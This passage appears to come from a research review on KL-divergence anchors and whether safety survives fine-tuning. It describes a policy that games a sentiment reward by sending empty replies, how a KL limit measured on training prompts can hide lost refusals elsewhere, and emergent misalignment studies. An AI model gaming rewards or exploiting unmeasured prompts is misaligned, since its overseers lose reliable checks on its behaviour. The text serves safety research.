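To see whether anything similar happens with a real language model, the researchers set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, wrote the student's lines, and a policy anchored to the same model played the teacher. A small sentiment classifier rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward.

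The researchers could not get a constant KL penalty to work. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also kept the policy from learning anything. They instead built a policy whose total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to send empty replies. When the teacher says nothing, the student usually says nothing too, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5 each time. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it did the same things less reliably. In both cases, it used most of its budget in the first few turns, because after several empty turns Mixtral predicts more of them,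 and continuing adds almost no KL divergence.

Ten nats correspond to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy was further from the human text than from the model trained on that text, as the theory predicts. But they could only guess how often real teachers do this.

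Longer conversations did not weaken the effect. When the same total budget was spread over more tokens, empty turns were about as frequent as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A low divergence per token can therefore be misleading, and the paper recommends that developers consider the total divergence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred plain Mixtral to the 10-nat policy 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

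The experiment is small, with only three runs at each budget after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had not learned to earn as much reward. It also doesn't confirm every step of the theory. In the theorem's argument, a strategy is simple because it maximizes the reward, which is not why silence is simple. The experiment does show that a base model assigns enough probability to simple, inhuman behaviour for an optimizer to find it and settle on it.

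### A more cautious anchor

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the anchor with an imitator they call pessimistic. It keeps the models of the demonstrator that remain most plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three such models give a harmful action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%. An imitator that weighted them equally would give the action 2%, while the pessimistic one gives it 0%. Across all actions, these lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

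This repairs the broken link between policy and demonstrator. If the set includes the true model of the demonstrator, the cautious anchor never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The ratio policy/anchor is then at least as large as policy/demonstrator for every action, so

KL(policy ‖ anchor) ≥ KL(policy ‖ demonstrator)

and any limit on the left is also a limit on the right. A designer can make the chance of losing the true model from the set as small as desired by admitting less plausible models, at the price of more requests for help. These requests do become rarer with time: the sum of the cubes of their probabilities stays finite over an infinite future.

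Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. Training several models and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns might approximate it, but the authors are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every plausible view of the demonstrator. They also accept that keeping a policy this close to human behaviour could mean losing some superhuman performance.

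### Which assumptions hold for present models

The theorem's most important assumption holds well for real models. Pretraining and SFT minimize a KL divergence with the data distribution as the first argument, so a real anchor also keeps some probability on behaviour that its demonstrators would never show. Developers then usually apply a KL penalty with the policy as the first argument, as in the theorem.

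The trusted demonstrator is harder to find. Web text comes from all sorts of people, and an anchor distilled from another model imitates that model. The proof requires only that the demonstrator avoid the outcomes the developer is worried about, but a developer using an undocumented anchor may not know who the demonstrators were. Even a cautious imitator would not help if the source it imitates is untrustworthy.

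The paper also describes the anchors of leading language models as purely predictive. That fits the SFT anchor of InstructGPT, but not an instruct model that has already been through RLHF or DPO. Earlier safety training could make the next stage safer than the theorem suggests. If it cut the probability of a harmful action from 1% to one in a million, always taking that action would require a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the anchor instead of 4.6. A flawed earlier reward could just as easily have reduced the divergence needed for some bad behaviour.

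Most developers penalize divergence rather than cap it, which can be a much weaker restraint. At β = 0.001, which Cho and colleagues used for their larger model, the 20 nats of divergence that produced the silent teacher would lower the reward by 0.02. However, Cohen and colleagues judged both their base model and their training too weak to show the full failure, in which an agent waits for something new to happen and then abandons human-like behaviour altogether. The theorem is best read as a reason not to rely on a KL limit as optimizers improve, but it doesn't predict what an ordinary fine-tuning run on mathematics will do.

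### How small steps add up

Even if a developer trusts the original anchor, the model may be held close to a different one. Each new team usually takes the latest model as its anchor, and some teams also replace the anchor during a run, as Zhang and colleagues do. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 2% of a set of harmful requests. Three teams fine-tune it in turn, and each keeps its policy within 0.05 nats of the model it received. The table gives the highest unsafe rate that this limit allows after each stage.

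| Stage | Highest unsafe rate | KL from the previous model | KL from the first anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 7.8% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 17.5% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 30.5% | 0.05 | 0.59 |

After three stages of 0.05 nats each, the final model is 0.59 nats from the first anchor, much more than the 0.15 nats the stages add up to. If a single team had worked from the original model with a limit of 0.15 nats, the unsafe rate could have reached only about 13.5%.

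*Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, gives an example of the same effect. The centre of a bell curve (or its equivalent in many dimensions) shifts by the same amount v at every step, while the width stays the same. Each step has a divergence of |v|²/2 from the one before. After K steps the centre has moved by Kv, so the divergence from the start is K²|v|²/2. That is nine times the one-step divergence after three steps, and a hundred times after ten. For the unsafe rate in the table, the divergence grows slightly faster, to nearly twelve times its one-stage value after three stages, because the anchor's rate is only 2% and reverse KL heavily penalises making rare behaviour common.

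These are worst cases, in which every stage shifts the model in the same direction. If the shifts of the bell curve were at right angles to one another, the total divergence would be only the sum of the stages' divergences. A later stage could also undo an earlier one. But successive teams often want similar things, so a series of rewards for helpfulness or task completion could plausibly keep making the model less likely to refuse.

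There is a general limit on the damage. *MMLA* (2026), which proposes an architecture for models that keep learning, proves that the change in any rate over K stages is at most

√(κ₁/2) + √(κ₂/2) + … + √(κ_K/2)

where κᵢ is the divergence allowed at stage i. At 0.05 nats each stage contributes about 16 percentage points, so three stages could change the unsafe rate by at most 47 points, compared with the 28.5 in the table. After seven such stages the bound passes 100 points and excludes nothing.

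Applying even this bound requires knowing how many training stages there were and how far each one moved the model. The last team can't learn this from its own training log.

### Prompts outside the training set

Every divergence discussed so far has included the situation in which harm might occur. Cohen and colleagues ensure this by defining divergence as the worst case over everything the agent might observe. In practice, however, a KL penalty is measured only on the prompts in the training data.

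Training a model on mathematics can change how it answers a request for a weapon, because a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt. If no such request appears in training, the KL penalty does not measure the change. The closed-form theory omits this effect because it sets the policy's probabilities separately for each prompt. If the reward is zero on every prompt outside the target task, as Cho and colleagues assume of a well-designed reward, the best policy in that theory matches the anchor on those prompts.

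Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, set out what the penalty restrains in terms of the weights. Let u be the vector of changes to the weights. For small changes,

average KL(policy ‖ anchor) ≈ ½ uᵀFu

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the anchor's responses are to changes to the weights in each direction. It is the average of ggᵀ over many training prompts and responses sampled from the anchor, where g is the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the weights.

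A direction that hardly affects responses to the training prompts has a value near zero in F, so the model can move a long way in it with little increase in the penalty. For example, a model might have two weights that don't interact, with Fisher values of 1 and 0.0001 on the training prompts. Changing the second weight by 0.1 then adds the same penalty as changing the first by 0.001. If the second weight controls refusals, the penalty does very little to protect them.

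One can penalize the distance between the weights themselves, as Latif and colleagues do in a method for restoring a reasoning model's safety. This amounts to replacing F with the identity matrix, which penalizes changes in every direction equally, whether or not they affect the model's outputs on the training prompts. But equally large changes in weights can have very different effects on behaviour. To derive a limit on the unsafe rate from a limit on weight changes, one would need to know how steeply the unsafe rate can vary with the weights, which the researchers did not estimate. They add that such a limit would restrict improvement as well as deterioration, and so is "not a safety certificate".

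### How much a measured divergence allows

Suppose that a developer has measured the divergence on the right prompts. Pinsker's inequality then limits how far any rate can move. If κ is the average KL divergence over a set of prompts, and a judge labels each response as safe or unsafe,

| unsafe rate of policy − unsafe rate of anchor | ≤ √(κ/2)

Latif and colleagues apply Pinsker's inequality to each prompt and then Jensen's inequality to the average. At κ = 0.02 nats, the resulting bound, √(κ/2), is 0.1, so the unsafe rate could change by up to 10 percentage points.

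This bound is nearly exact for rates around one half, since going from 50% to 60% requires a divergence of 0.0201 nats. For rare behaviour, it overstates the possible increase. From a starting rate of 2%, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows an increase only to 5.4%, though that still nearly triples the number of unsafe responses.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, derive an approximation that explains the difference. When a policy may move up to ρ nats from its anchor, the average of any score can fall by roughly

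√( 2ρ · variance of the score )

A yes-or-no label with rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½, where the formula gives the same bound as Pinsker's inequality. An anchor that almost always responds safely has low variance, so a given divergence can lower its safety rate much less than that of an anchor that sometimes refuses and sometimes complies.

The limit from Pinsker's inequality also depends heavily on whether divergence is measured per token or per response. Latif and colleagues logged an average divergence below about 0.0019 per token during a GRPO run, with responses roughly 750 to 790 tokens long. Per-token divergences add up over a response, so the total could be as high as about 1.5 nats, which would permit a change of some 85 percentage points. Putting the per-token figure straight into the formula would wrongly give a limit of 3 points. The logged divergence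 is only an estimate, because the software sampled tokens at a reduced temperature but computed probabilities without it.

This figure also describes only one context. In training, a system prompt placed before each conversation instructed the model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers then tested the model without the system prompt because they expected most users of an open model to run it that way. They point out that a bound measured with the system prompt does not apply to chats without one.

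A policy can match its anchor exactly on the training prompts and still be much less safe on others. Suppose every training prompt includes a system prompt, and with it the anchor and policy give identical responses, refusing 99% of harmful requests. Without it, the anchor refuses 90% and the policy 40%. The divergence in training is zero, but the divergence in plain chat, counting only whether the model refuses, is 0.75 nats. Real models may not differ this sharply between the two contexts, since both use the same weights, but nothing in the training objective prevents it. The same problem can arise with other languages, long conversations, tool calls and the trigger phrase of a backdoor. *TMS* (2026) proves a similar bound for forgetting in general, which also requires the divergence on the evaluation prompts.

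An average can hide the problem even when the training set includes harmful requests. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, an overall average of 0.02 nats allows 2 nats on each harmful prompt, provided the model's behavior on the other prompts doesn't change. Two nats are enough to cut the refusal rate from 90% to 5%. This alters fewer than one response per hundred prompts on average, well within the 10-point bound. Developers who want to rely on a KL measurement for safety should therefore report it separately for harmful requests, per response, and in the context where people will use the model.

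### Does divergence on the new task predict losses elsewhere?

Mathematically, behaviour on uncovered prompts can change freely, but whether it does is an empirical question. The best-known evidence comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which reported that forgetting correlated with divergence on the new task, measured as KL(anchor ‖ policy).

Their R² of 0.96, the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for, comes from a toy experiment. They trained a small network on images of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further on the digits only. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so "4" was acceptable for a picture of an 8, and many different policies could be perfectly accurate. They ran SFT and reinforcement learning with a wide range of settings and measured how much the network had forgotten about clothing. When forgetting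 was plotted against KL divergence, the results from both methods followed a single curve.

Other measures did worse. The R² was 0.80 for total variation distance, between 0.34 and 0.58 for changes in the weights, and about 0.5 for changes in the network's activations. Reverse KL, which most penalties use, reached 0.93.

In a more direct test on the toy task, the researchers calculated which perfectly accurate policy was closest to the original and generated SFT labels from it. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because the researchers chose the target for its low divergence and forgetting fell as predicted.

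For language models, the R² was 0.71 in experiments that trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating both KL and accuracy. They cannot yet explain why a shift on one task should disrupt others. The divergence on the new task may roughly measure how much training has disturbed the network overall, since the updates that change answers on that task also affect other prompts. If so, it would be a useful warning sign, but it would not protect any particular behaviour.

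In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a looser relationship. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, using reinforcement learning and two kinds of SFT. The correlation between KL divergence and the average performance drop on other tasks was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit. One Llama model trained on the arithmetic puzzles reached a KL divergence of 70.6 nats and lost nothing on other tasks, while one Qwen model trained on general knowledge reached only 3 nats and lost 14 percentage points.

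Part of this weakness comes from combining tasks with very different scales. SFT on the arithmetic puzzles produced divergences of 800 to 1,250 nats, compared with 3 to 61 on the other two tasks. Within each task, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the others, though each task has only six runs. Most of that correlation reflects the gap between reinforcement learning, which had low divergence and little forgetting, and SFT, which had more of both. KL divergence poorly predicted which of the two SFT methods would forget more. In four of the six direct comparisons, the model with the higher divergence forgot less.

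Neither paper offers much support for the KL penalty itself. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without it. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO at β = 0.05 and β = 0 and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting in nearly every case; the exception was Llama models trained on instruction following. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they attribute the low forgetting to training on the model's own outputs.

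For safety, the main limitation is what the researchers measured. Shenfeld and colleagues used benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following, plus TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but averaged them with the other tasks before computing the correlation. A model could stop refusing most harmful requests and still show only a modest drop in its average score, so the correlation of 0.52 does not measure how well KL divergence predicts safety.

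Sabbaghi and colleagues used GRPO to train Mistral and Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems under many settings, without a KL penalty. As the models diverged further from their safety-trained versions, a reward model gave their answers to harmful requests lower scores, though the decline was smaller in larger models. In a further 48 fine-tuning runs on Mistral, most ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from their starting point. Within that range, a model could lose safety while remaining useful. Beyond 0.3, its general helpfulness collapsed as well, so a developer would probably notice.

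How much safety the model lost also depended on how the researchers had made the anchor. Some anchors came from a variant of GRPO that tries to improve the worst-case reward within a KL neighbourhood of the current policy, by giving extra weight to the lowest-scoring responses. These anchors scored about the same as the ordinary ones on safety before fine-tuning, but kept more of it afterwards at comparable divergences. Mathematical ability showed a similar pattern. Two versions of a Qwen model both solved 73% of a set of competition problems, but after the same training on code, one solved 64.5% and the other 42%. A developer who downloads an anchor without a training record can measure its safety, but would have to fine-tune it and test it again to find out how easily fine-tuning reduces that safety.

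## How much safety survives fine-tuning in controlled experiments?

The simplest way to learn how a KL penalty affects safety is to fine-tune the same anchor on the same data with and without the penalty. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) reports this comparison for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

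### A penalty on the fine-tuning data

Kaczér and colleagues used two anchors, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Little is known about how either became safe, since the training data of both is private, according to Cho and colleagues. Kaczér and colleagues presumed that the models were aligned. On their test questions, the 7B model gave misaligned answers only 0.08% of the time.

They fine-tuned these anchors on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples and LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The penalized runs used the ordinary SFT loss plus β times the KL divergence from the anchor, with β = 0.1. They computed this divergence only on the fine-tuning data, so the penalty did not cover the test questions.

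The test consisted of eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. With the penalty, the 7B model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.0% to 0.4% after training on insecure code, from 25.3% to 2.2% after legal advice, from 19.8% to 1.6% after medical advice, and from 26.3% to 2.0% after security advice.

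The study compared the penalty with four other defences. LDIFS penalizes changes in the model's internal activations instead of its outputs. Persona vectors add a direction associated with "evil" behaviour to the activations during training, to reduce how far training shifts the weights in that direction. Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea through a training prompt that describes the model as an evil assistant. Interleaving mixes ordinary instruction data, selected at random or by a rule, into the fine-tuning set. The table shows the published rates averaged over the four datasets.

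| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions, 7B | Misaligned answers in the trained domain, 7B | Misaligned answers to general questions, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | – |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 22.8% | 0.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 4.5% |
| Interleaving, random (5%) | 2.2% | 35.5% | 5.2% |
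| Interleaving, selected (5%) | 1.0% | 36.3% | 4.5% |

The KL penalty removed roughly nine-tenths of the emergent misalignment, although it doesn't measure misalignment and the mathematics doesn't guarantee such a reduction. Misalignment probably fell because the penalty made the model learn less of everything in the data. The penalty also reduced the rate of bad answers in the trained domain, from 35.7% to 19.2%.

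A sweep over β supports this reading. On medical advice, β = 0.01 did not reduce the bad advice and left general misalignment at 15.4%. β = 0.3 eliminated the general misalignment but also cut the bad advice from 51.7% to 6.6%. An intermediate setting separated the trained behavior from general misalignment well only in the insecure code experiment. At β = 0.03, that model still wrote insecure code about as often as without a penalty, and only 0.5% of its general answers were misaligned.

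Each of these rates comes from a single training run. The paper reports the penalized legal run at β = 0.1 twice, once as 2.2% and once as 3.0%, which gives some idea of the noise. Differences of about a percentage point between the better defences probably mean little, but the drop from 18.8% to 1.6% is far too large to be noise.

Incoherent answers never count as misaligned, so the misalignment rates need to be read alongside coherence. Without a defence, 18% of the 7B model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 13% under selected interleaving, 1.3% under the KL penalty and 1.1% for the original model. The KL penalty therefore kept coherence closest to the original model's level, although selected interleaving had a slightly lower misalignment rate.

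### What the penalty costs on harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues wanted a defence that a company could apply to every customer's fine-tuning job, most of which are harmless. To test whether the KL penalty interferes with learning harmless tasks, they invented OpSwap, in which the model simplifies arithmetic expressions whose operators may have changed meanings. In the first altered version, plus and times swap meanings, so 4 + 2 equals 8.

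After ordinary SFT, the model solved 30% to 38% of problems in the three versions with altered arithmetic. With the KL penalty it solved 0% or 1%, the same as before training. On problems with ordinary arithmetic, it solved 48% with the penalty and 37% without. The anchor gives "4 + 2 = 8" a very low probability, and the KL term penalises raising that probability, just as it would for dangerous advice. The other defences all left the model able to learn the altered arithmetic.

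OpSwap is a deliberately extreme case. The researchers also trained the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that rarely appears in post-training data. The model's score rose from zero to 41.6% without a penalty and 44.6% with one, so a penalty doesn't necessarily hurt performance on an unfamiliar task. The important difference may be that Faroese requires the model to learn something it doesn't know, whereas OpSwap requires it to abandon something it does confidently.

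In reinforcement learning, stronger KL penalties reduced task performance more. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered 66% of a sample of school mathematics problems correctly before training and 91% after GRPO without a penalty. With a penalty, the final score was 88% at β = 0.1, 78% at β = 0.3, and 61% at β = 1, which is below the starting point. These scores are averages over three runs. The result at β = 0.1 suggests that a moderate penalty reduces performance only slightly when the anchor can already do much of the task.

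The paper's preferred defence is selected interleaving, which it calls Interleaving++. It draws on a public set of harmless questions and answers and gives each pair a score:

score = (L_mis − L_anchor) / (L_anchor + ε)

L is a model's average loss per token on the answer, and is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. L_mis is the average of this loss over several models that the researchers had deliberately misaligned on other datasets, and ε is a small constant. High-scoring answers are therefore likely under the anchor and unlikely under the misaligned models. Many of these answers were refusals, and training on them made the model incoherent on general questions, so the researchers removed refusals with a keyword filter and added the highest-scoring remaining answers to the fine-tuning data.

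With 5% extra data, selected interleaving cut the 7B model's emergent misalignment by 94% on average and did not affect OpSwap or the narrow tasks. Its advantage over the KL penalty is less clear at 32B, where the penalty did better on three of the four datasets with 5% extra data. However, raising the share to 50% reduced emergent misalignment under selected interleaving to an average of 0.3%.

Interleaving may help when the anchor's history is unknown, because the added answers come from an outside dataset and could in principle teach a flawed anchor better behavior. However, the selection rule still uses the anchor as its example of an aligned model, so it would presumably select worse data if the anchor were not aligned.

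### Penalties on other prompts

Penalizing divergence on the fine-tuning data restrains both the narrow behaviour and its spread to other domains. A developer who wants to restrain only the spread can instead compute the penalty on data from those domains. The research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* trained models to give bad medical advice while using a KL penalty to preserve their behaviour in other domains. The models learned to give the bad advice but still answered general questions normally.

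Kaczér and colleagues report that in the full study by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, misalignment became general again after minimal training without the penalty. The study compared the representations behind narrow and general misalignment, and found that the general one achieved a lower loss on the training data and was more robust to perturbations. Becoming generally misaligned also took a smaller change to the weights. These differences may explain why the model tends to leave the narrow solution when it is trained without the penalty.

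A developer who downloads such a model would not discover the problem by asking general safety questions, and might fine-tune it without the same penalty. If the publisher didn't mention the bad medical data, the developer would have little reason to expect that a short fine-tuning run could spread its effects. But the model in this experiment had already learned harmful behaviour in one domain, so the result doesn't imply that every safe model becomes misaligned once a penalty is removed.

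*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) computed the penalty on harmful requests instead. Its experiments used a hypothetical company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, some of which is malicious. A typical run used 1,000 customer examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful questions and answers and the rest came from a harmless task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The training loss included the forward KL divergence, KL(anchor ‖ policy), computed on 100 of the company's own safety prompts.

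Adding the two losses together isn't always enough, because the customer's data may pull the weights in a direction that makes the safety loss worse. SafeGrad therefore edits the update. Write u for the gradient of the customer's loss and s for the gradient of the safety loss. If their dot product is negative, the method replaces u with

u′ = u − (u·s / |s|²) s

which removes the part of u that directly opposes s. It then adds the safety gradient as usual. With harmless customer data, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.02, so there was almost nothing to remove. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and to −0.16 when all of it was.

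The main experiments used Gemma-3-4B-IT, Google's small instruction-tuned model. Averaged over the five levels of harmful data, its unsafe rate was 49.4% after plain SFT and 4.0% with SafeGrad, as judged by Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Accuracy on the customer's task fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%. SafeGrad's unsafe rate was also low with Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2.9%) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (5.8%), and it hardly rose as the share of harmful data grew. By contrast, mixing safety examples into the customer's data gave an unsafe rate of 3.1% when 5% of the data was harmful but 37.5% when 25% was.

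Yi and colleagues also replaced the KL loss with SFT on written refusals, keeping the gradient edit. With only ten safety prompts, the unsafe rate was 4.6% using the KL loss and 31.5% using SFT. With 100 prompts, and a fifth of the customer's data harmful, the rates were 4.4% and 11.7%. The anchor's full distribution over next tokens contains much more information than one example refusal, which probably explains why so few prompts were enough. The KL version needed about twice as much compute, partly because it also runs the anchor. Both versions used the gradient edit, so we can't tell from this comparison how well the KL loss would work alone.

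These results depend heavily on a good anchor. If the anchor complies with some of the safety prompts, the KL loss will preserve that compliance, while SFT on written refusals would teach the model to refuse. A developer who doesn't know how an anchor was trained can at least read its answers to 100 safety prompts before using them as a target.

### Verifiable rewards from safer and less safe anchors

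The fine-tuning data in these experiments included harmful examples. Cho and colleagues studied the more ordinary case of training on harmless mathematics or code. Before and after training, they tested the models on five sets of harmful requests, 1,418 in all. The largest set, I-BeaverTails, has 1,000 prompts covering many kinds of harm. The other four cover hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and general harmful questions. A classifier from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, labelled each response harmful or harmless, and a second model rated how harmful it was from 0 to 4.

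Across six models trained with RLVR, the unsafe rate fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, and the harmfulness rating was almost unchanged. Across two models trained with SFT on reasoning examples, the unsafe rate rose by 24.8 points and the rating by 0.83. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains safety, but their six RLVR models started from anchors that varied greatly in safety. The next table pools the published rates for the five sets, weighting each set by its number of prompts.

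| Anchor | Fine-tuning | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
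| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1-32B) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement under RLVR comes entirely from the two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an anchor that complied with most harmful requests. The other four models became slightly less safe, by 0.6 to 4.0 points. Of these four, the 32B model had the safest anchor and the largest drop in safety. Its unsafe rate on I-BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase several times the standard error of either figure, and its harmfulness rating also rose.

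This 4-point rise doesn't overturn the main comparison, because it is much smaller than the 15- and 34-point rises that followed SFT from the same 32B anchor. But "RLVR maintains safety" describes the average better than it describes the anchors that were safe to begin with. The paper's statistical test pooled all the models and looked for an overall increase in harm, so improvements from the least safe anchor could hide small losses of safety from the others.

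Even the mathematics model's improvement is hard to interpret. With REINFORCE++, an algorithm related to GRPO, its unsafe rate on I-BeaverTails fell from 63% to 38%, but its average harmfulness rating fell only from 2.90 to 2.76 out of 4. The HarmBench classifier doesn't count vague or very short instances of harm, so the trained model may have given harmful answers that were less usable without refusing many more requests.

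The RLVR and SFT models also differ in how much they learned. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 13% of the 2024 AIME problems before training, 17% after RLVR, and 53% and 60% after the two SFT runs, which used other datasets. The RLVR model may therefore have lost less safety partly because it learned less. The study did not compare runs with and without a KL penalty, so we can't say how much the penalty contributed to the difference in safety. The very small values of β suggest that it contributed little.

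### Restoring a model that has already lost safety

If the starting model is already unsafe, a developer needs the policy to move away from the anchor on safety while keeping the anchor's abilities. Latif and colleagues tried this with VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model derived from Qwen2.5-3B. Its unsafe rate was 15.4%, compared with 10.5% for the Qwen model, so its reasoning training had apparently made it less safe.

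They trained it in three ways, with a common reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones helpfully. One was GRPO with a KL penalty towards VibeThinker. The other two used evolution strategies, which need no gradients. At each step, the software makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies' answers, and moves the weights towards the noise that scored well. The full method also pulls the weights back to where they started:

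θ ← θ + α [ g − k (θ − θ₀) ]

Here θ is the current weights, θ₀ is the starting weights, g is the update direction computed from the scores, and α is the step size. The strength of the pull, k, was 10 in the anchored version and 0 in the other.

The researchers then tested each model on 200 harmful requests, with eight responses to each. A judge model assessed both the visible reasoning and the final answer, because the reasoning can contain dangerous help even when the final answer is a refusal.

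| Model | Unsafe rate | Change, with 95% interval (points) | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | – | 93.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 15.2% | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) | 88.0% |
| Evolution strategies, no anchor | 13.8% | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) | 91.5% |
| Evolution strategies, weight anchor | 9.9% | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) | 92.5% |

The anchored version brought the unsafe rate slightly below that of the Qwen model and lost almost no mathematical ability. Pulling the weights back towards an unsafe model made the result safer, which seems odd at first. The two evolution runs had only 30 distinct training prompts, so the unanchored one may have adapted to those prompts in ways that didn't carry over to the test. The 3.8-point difference between them has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.1, but that interval reflects only the choice of test prompts. Each method was trained only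 once, and another random seed might have produced a different gap.

The comparison with GRPO is weaker still. GRPO training used 1,000 prompts, most of them harmful, while the evolution runs used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. It also generated 19,200 responses, against 90,000 for the anchored evolution run. Latif and colleagues say that, because of these differences, the difference in results can't be attributed to the optimizer. They also did not isolate the effect of the KL penalty, so GRPO's failure here is not evidence that the penalty blocked the repair. Sabbaghi and colleagues showed that GRPO with a KL penalty can teach safety in other conditions.

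The 9.9% figure warrants caution for other reasons too. Claude Opus 4.8 both supplied the training reward and judged the test, so the trained model may have learned that judge's particular preferences. The researchers had also checked earlier exploratory runs against the 200 test requests. They call for fresh test sets, more seeds, and trials on other model families.

A developer who knew that VibeThinker's parent was the safer Qwen model could also use the Qwen model as the anchor on harmful requests and VibeThinker as the anchor on mathematics. The developer would need to test whether the two penalties work together.

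### The same fine-tuning from different anchors

VibeThinker and a Qwen instruct model differ in their abilities and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of earlier safety training. A cleaner experiment would give copies of one model different safety training, then fine-tune every copy in the same way. Sabbaghi and colleagues did something close to this. They had seen safety decline as fine-tuning moved a model away from its starting point, and wanted safety training that would make this decline less steep.

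Their variant of GRPO is called Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO). Ordinary safety training maximizes the average reward of the model it produces. FRPO instead maximizes the lowest average reward that any later fine-tuning could cause within a given KL distance:

maximize over π: [ minimum over q of E_q[r] ] − β · KL(π ‖ a), where KL(q ‖ π) ≤ ρ

Here a is the anchor for the safety training, π is the model the developer will release, and q is a model someone else might later fine-tune from π. ρ limits how far q can be from π. The developer doesn't need to know the later task, because the minimum covers every q within that limit.

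This looks expensive, because it seems to require trying out many future models. But the worst q has a simple form. It is the released model reweighted towards its own low-reward responses:

q(y) ∝ π(y) · exp( −r(y)/λ )

This resembles the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed. The parameter λ depends on ρ: the further a later developer may go, the smaller it is. Substituting the worst q back into the objective, and treating λ as a fixed setting, leaves

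maximize −λ ln E_π[ exp( −r/λ ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ a)

which a developer can estimate from the released model's own samples. As λ grows, the first term approaches the ordinary average reward.

The first term can favour a model with consistent rewards over one with a higher average. Suppose every response from one model earns a safety reward of 0.90, while another model earns 1 on 91% of its responses and 0 on the other 9%. Ordinary training would select the second model because its average is higher, at 0.91. With λ = 0.2, however, the FRPO term is 0.90 for the first model and only 0.47 for the second, because fine-tuning could amplify the second model's occasional unsafe responses. A shift of 0.1 nats can raise their share from 9% to 24% and cut the average reward to 0.76. Any reweighting of the first model's responses leaves its average at 0.90.

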